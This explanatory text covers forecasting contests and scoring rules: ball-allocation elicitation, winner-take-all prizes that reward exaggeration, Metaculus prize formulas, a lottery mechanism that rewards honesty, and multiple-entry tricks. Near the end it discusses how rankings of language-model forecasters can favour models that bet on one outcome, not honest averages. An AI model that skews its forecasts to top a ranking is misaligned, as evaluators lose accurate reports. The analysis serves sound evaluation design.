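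The formula also assumes that the person knows the probability for each trial. Someone who thinks a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and considers the two equally likely, believes the next toss is 50–50. But their best guess for the number of heads in ten tosses is 1 or 9, not 5. The method needs an event that can be repeated, so it does not suit a question about a single election.

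### Allocating balls to bins

A person can report a whole distribution by dividing a fixed number of balls among bins that stand for the possible outcomes, a method used by Goldstein and Rothschild (2014). The person chooses all the entries in the resulting list together and can repeat outcomes, and the payment rule determines whether the list's proportions match the person's belief. Drawing one ball at random and paying the person if it matches the outcome would be the linear rule again, so the person would maximize their expected payment by putting every ball in the most likely bin.

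Drawing two balls, and returning the first before drawing the second, works better. The draws are then independent, even though the person chose the contents of the bins, so the two-draw quadratic reward applies. Its values run from −1 to 1, so it can also be turned into a chance of winning a prize:

- If at least one ball comes from the correct bin, the person wins.
- If both are wrong but from different bins, a coin toss decides.
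- If both are from the same wrong bin, the person loses.

With ten balls and a belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best allocation is five, three and two, which gives a 0.69 probability of winning. Putting all ten balls in the first bin lowers that probability to 0.5, but moving one ball from the first bin to the third lowers it by only one percentage point, to 0.68. The incentive near the honest report is as weak as in the lottery that Danz and colleagues tested, and people who see this incentive might deviate in the same way.

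### A prize for the best score

Lichtendahl and Winkler studied forecasters who want to outscore one another. Even under a strictly proper score, a single prize for the best score rewards exaggeration. With one yes/no question, the forecaster who reports the highest probability wins if the event happens, and the one who reports the lowest wins if it does not, so a forecaster in the middle never wins, however accurate the report.

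Adding more questions to a contest does not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose a contest has ten independent events, each with a 0.7 chance, and 20 entrants report 0.7 for all of them. Another entrant who does the same ties with them and has a 1/21 chance of the prize, about 5%. If that entrant instead reports 0.71 on every question, they win outright under squared error when at least eight events happen, which has a probability of 38%. This raises their expected total loss by only 0.001. Reporting 1 on every question wins with probability 15%, although it raises the expected loss from 2.1 to 3.0.

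Entrants can gain even more when a common cause links the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a long series of coin tosses. A hidden fair coin first sets the chance of heads for every toss at either 2/3 or 1/3. Before seeing any tosses, an honest forecaster reports 1/2 for each one. Of the other two entrants, one reports 2/3 for every toss and the other reports 1/3. The table shows their expected log rewards per toss.

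| Report | If heads has a 2/3 chance | If heads has a 1/3 chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average and almost never wins, because one of the other two has guessed the hidden coin correctly.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. The winner also tried to avoid forecasts similar to those of many competitors.

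Metaculus spreads its tournament prizes more widely. It scores entrants relative to other forecasters and gives each a share proportional to the square of their total score, or nothing if the total is negative. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. A rough calculation supports the claim for an entrant who expects to beat the average. The expected square of a total is its squared mean plus its variance. With n independent questions, the squared mean grows like n² and the variance only like n, so the best amount of exaggeration shrinks roughly like 1/n. If the questions share a common cause, the variance can also grow like n², and the incentive to exaggerate may remain. For this reason, Metaculus often gives less weight to highly correlated questions.

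Until March 2024, Metaculus used a rule that favoured gambling more. An entrant's share of the prize pool was proportional to the exponential of a total based on the log score. The exponential undoes the natural logarithm, so on a single question this amounts to the linear rule if the other entrants' results are held fixed and the total prize pool is large.

### A lottery that rewards honest entries

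A contest can have a single winner and still reward honesty if it chooses the winner partly at random. In the lottery mechanism of Witkowski and co-authors, each of n forecasters first receives a proper reward between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. For a single event, forecaster i then wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's reward − average reward of the others)

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster's chance of winning the prize rises in proportion to their own reward, so the report with the highest expected reward also gives the best chance of winning.

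For several events, the organiser runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, which gives skill more influence than a single lottery would. Suppose two forecasters have average squared errors of 0.15 and 0.20. The better one has a 52.5% chance of winning a single lottery, about a 69% chance of winning the most lotteries out of 100, and about a 94% chance of winning the most out of 1,000. When the number of forecasters, n, is large, each person's chance in any one lottery is close to 1/n, so the best forecaster needs many more events to stand out.

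The guarantee for several events requires forecasters to believe that the events are independent. A higher reward on one event reduces every rival's probability by an equal amount. If the events are independent, the value of this gain does not depend on how the event turns out, so the forecaster maximises the expected reward. In the hidden-coin example, however, an extra point might matter more in one case than in the other, so honesty could stop being optimal.

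A single lottery based on each person's average reward over all the events would not need independence. But the outcome would depend mostly on chance, and in the example the better forecaster would win only 52.5% of the time. In either version, someone who secretly enters twice almost doubles their chance of winning, so organisers have to prevent duplicate entries.

### Two entries with only the better one counted

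Suppose a contest openly allows two entries and counts only the better one. For a single event with a believed chance of 60%, an honest entry has an expected squared error of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Entries of 1 and 0 guarantee an error of zero. A forecaster would enter them whatever they believed, so the entries reveal nothing about that belief. This applies coverage within two answers to probabilities.

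The trick also works in a contest with several questions that counts only the entry with the better total score. The forecaster reports honestly in both entries on every question but one, and on that question reports 1 in one entry and 0 in the other. One of the entries is then certain to have no error on that question. The best choice is the question closest to 50–50, where this removes an expected error of up to 0.25. With four entries, the forecaster can cover every combination of outcomes on two questions, and with eight entries, on three.

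When questions share a cause, a forecaster can raise their expected reward across all of them by submitting two entries. In the hidden-coin example, submitting one entry of 2/3 for every toss and another of 1/3 for every toss gives an expected log reward of about −0.64 per toss whichever way the hidden coin lands, compared with −0.69 for an honest entry. To remove the advantage, the organiser can average the two scores or require the forecaster to choose one entry before the outcomes are known.

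### Rankings of machine forecasters

A ranking of language models can create the same incentive, although it may act on developers instead of models. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about American politics and economics in 2025 as of a date before the 2024 election. A model that assumes one election result in all its answers has a better chance of ranking first than an honest model, which averages over the possible results. Users or developers who then adopt the top model are giving a prize for the best score.

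This can happen without anyone intending it. If many models have different biases, some will happen to favour what occurred, and the highest-ranked model may owe its position to overconfidence. The same selection occurs when a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, since their answers are often inconsistent with one another.

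They recommend testing models on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that one election cannot affect all the results. In the hidden-coin example with one period, a forecaster who commits to 2/3 beats the honest one half the time. With five periods, each with its own hidden coin and many tosses, the committed forecaster has to guess at least four coins correctly to win, which has a probability of 19%. With ten periods, the probability of winning falls to about 5%. But a large field weakens this protection, because if 32 models bet on every possible combination of five hidden coins, one of them will get all five right.

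Errors in recording outcomes create a different incentive to misreport, even for a single forecaster. If a fraction η of yes/no outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, the chance that the record will say "yes" is

η + (1 − 2η)p

Under a strictly proper score, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened, instead of the probability p that it happens. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster whose belief is 0.99 should report about 0.96. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one set of questions resolved by an automated search system. Because the score is still proper for the recorded outcome, the remedy is to improve the records instead of replacing the score.
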